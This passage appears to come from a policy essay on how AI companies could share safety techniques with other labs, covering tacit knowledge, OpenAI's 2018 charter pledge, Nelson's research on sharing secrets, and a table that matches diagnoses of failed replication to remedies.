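Amodei explains that Anthropic was founded partly on the hope that other companies would adopt safety techniques once it published them. Publishing works best for techniques that people can write down. For example, anyone can reuse Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, but a smaller company might still need help with the grading and data. Anthropic could publish the missing parts if they are secrets, but it would also have to lend staff if they include a tacit skill.

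OpenAI came closer to this in its 2018 charter. It pledged that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. Assistance could include sending engineers, which would transfer skills that no paper contains. But the pledge applied only late in a race, so another laboratory couldn't use it to get help making an ordinary chatbot safer.

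A company can also share something without sharing enough. Nelson (2016), in *How to Share “A Really Good Secret”*, used 46 interviews and 58 oral histories to study how researchers in biotechnology and digital audio shared the practical knowledge behind four important techniques. The researchers relied on trust, withheld selected details, delayed disclosure and took out patents. Nelson argues that asking only whether scientists share is too simple, because what they share, when and with whom also matter.

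The obstacles to sharing go beyond commercial secrecy. Nelson cites a survey in which academic researchers' main reasons for refusing to share were the effort involved and the wish to protect their own or junior colleagues' chances of publishing. Effort will also be a problem for a laboratory that sincerely pledges to share its methods, because the engineers who could answer outsiders' questions are also training its next model.

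A useful pledge would therefore set aside staff time. The company could publish the method and its files, answer questions for three months, and host engineers from other organisations if they still couldn't make it work. These visits would also help train researchers, but visitors might see secrets unrelated to safety, so both sides would need to agree what information the visitors could take back. Competing companies would have to take care not to share commercial plans.

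The pledge could borrow its standard from patent law and require that a competent outside team be able to use the method without undue experimentation. If a company measured its compliance by the number of papers it published, it could keep the pledge without helping anyone.

### Choosing a remedy

| Diagnosis | Remedy that fits | Cost if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The company withheld the detail | Order disclosure, to a trusted auditor if publication would help attackers | If the missing part is a skill, the company hands over its secrets and the copy still fails |
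| The authors omitted the detail | Ask for it, and require complete files and automatic records | If the company is hiding it, polite requests waste months |
| The holder doesn't know what the outsider needs to hear | Let outsiders ask questions and show the holder their failed attempt | If the holder understands perfectly well, the questions produce only evasive answers |
| Nobody has recognised that the detail matters | Preserve raw records and have the company rerun the method with one thing changed | If somebody does know, the company pays for experiments to find what an engineer could have stated |
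| The knowledge is strictly tacit | Arrange working contact, or deposit a trained grader or labelled examples | If it is a secret, the company escapes a disclosure it could have made that afternoon |
| The outsiders lack computers or data rights | Provide computing time or a licence | If they lack knowledge, they repeat the same failure at greater expense |
| The original result was unsound | Have the original team repeat it in front of witnesses, and withdraw it if they can't | If the result is sound, other developers abandon a safety method that works |
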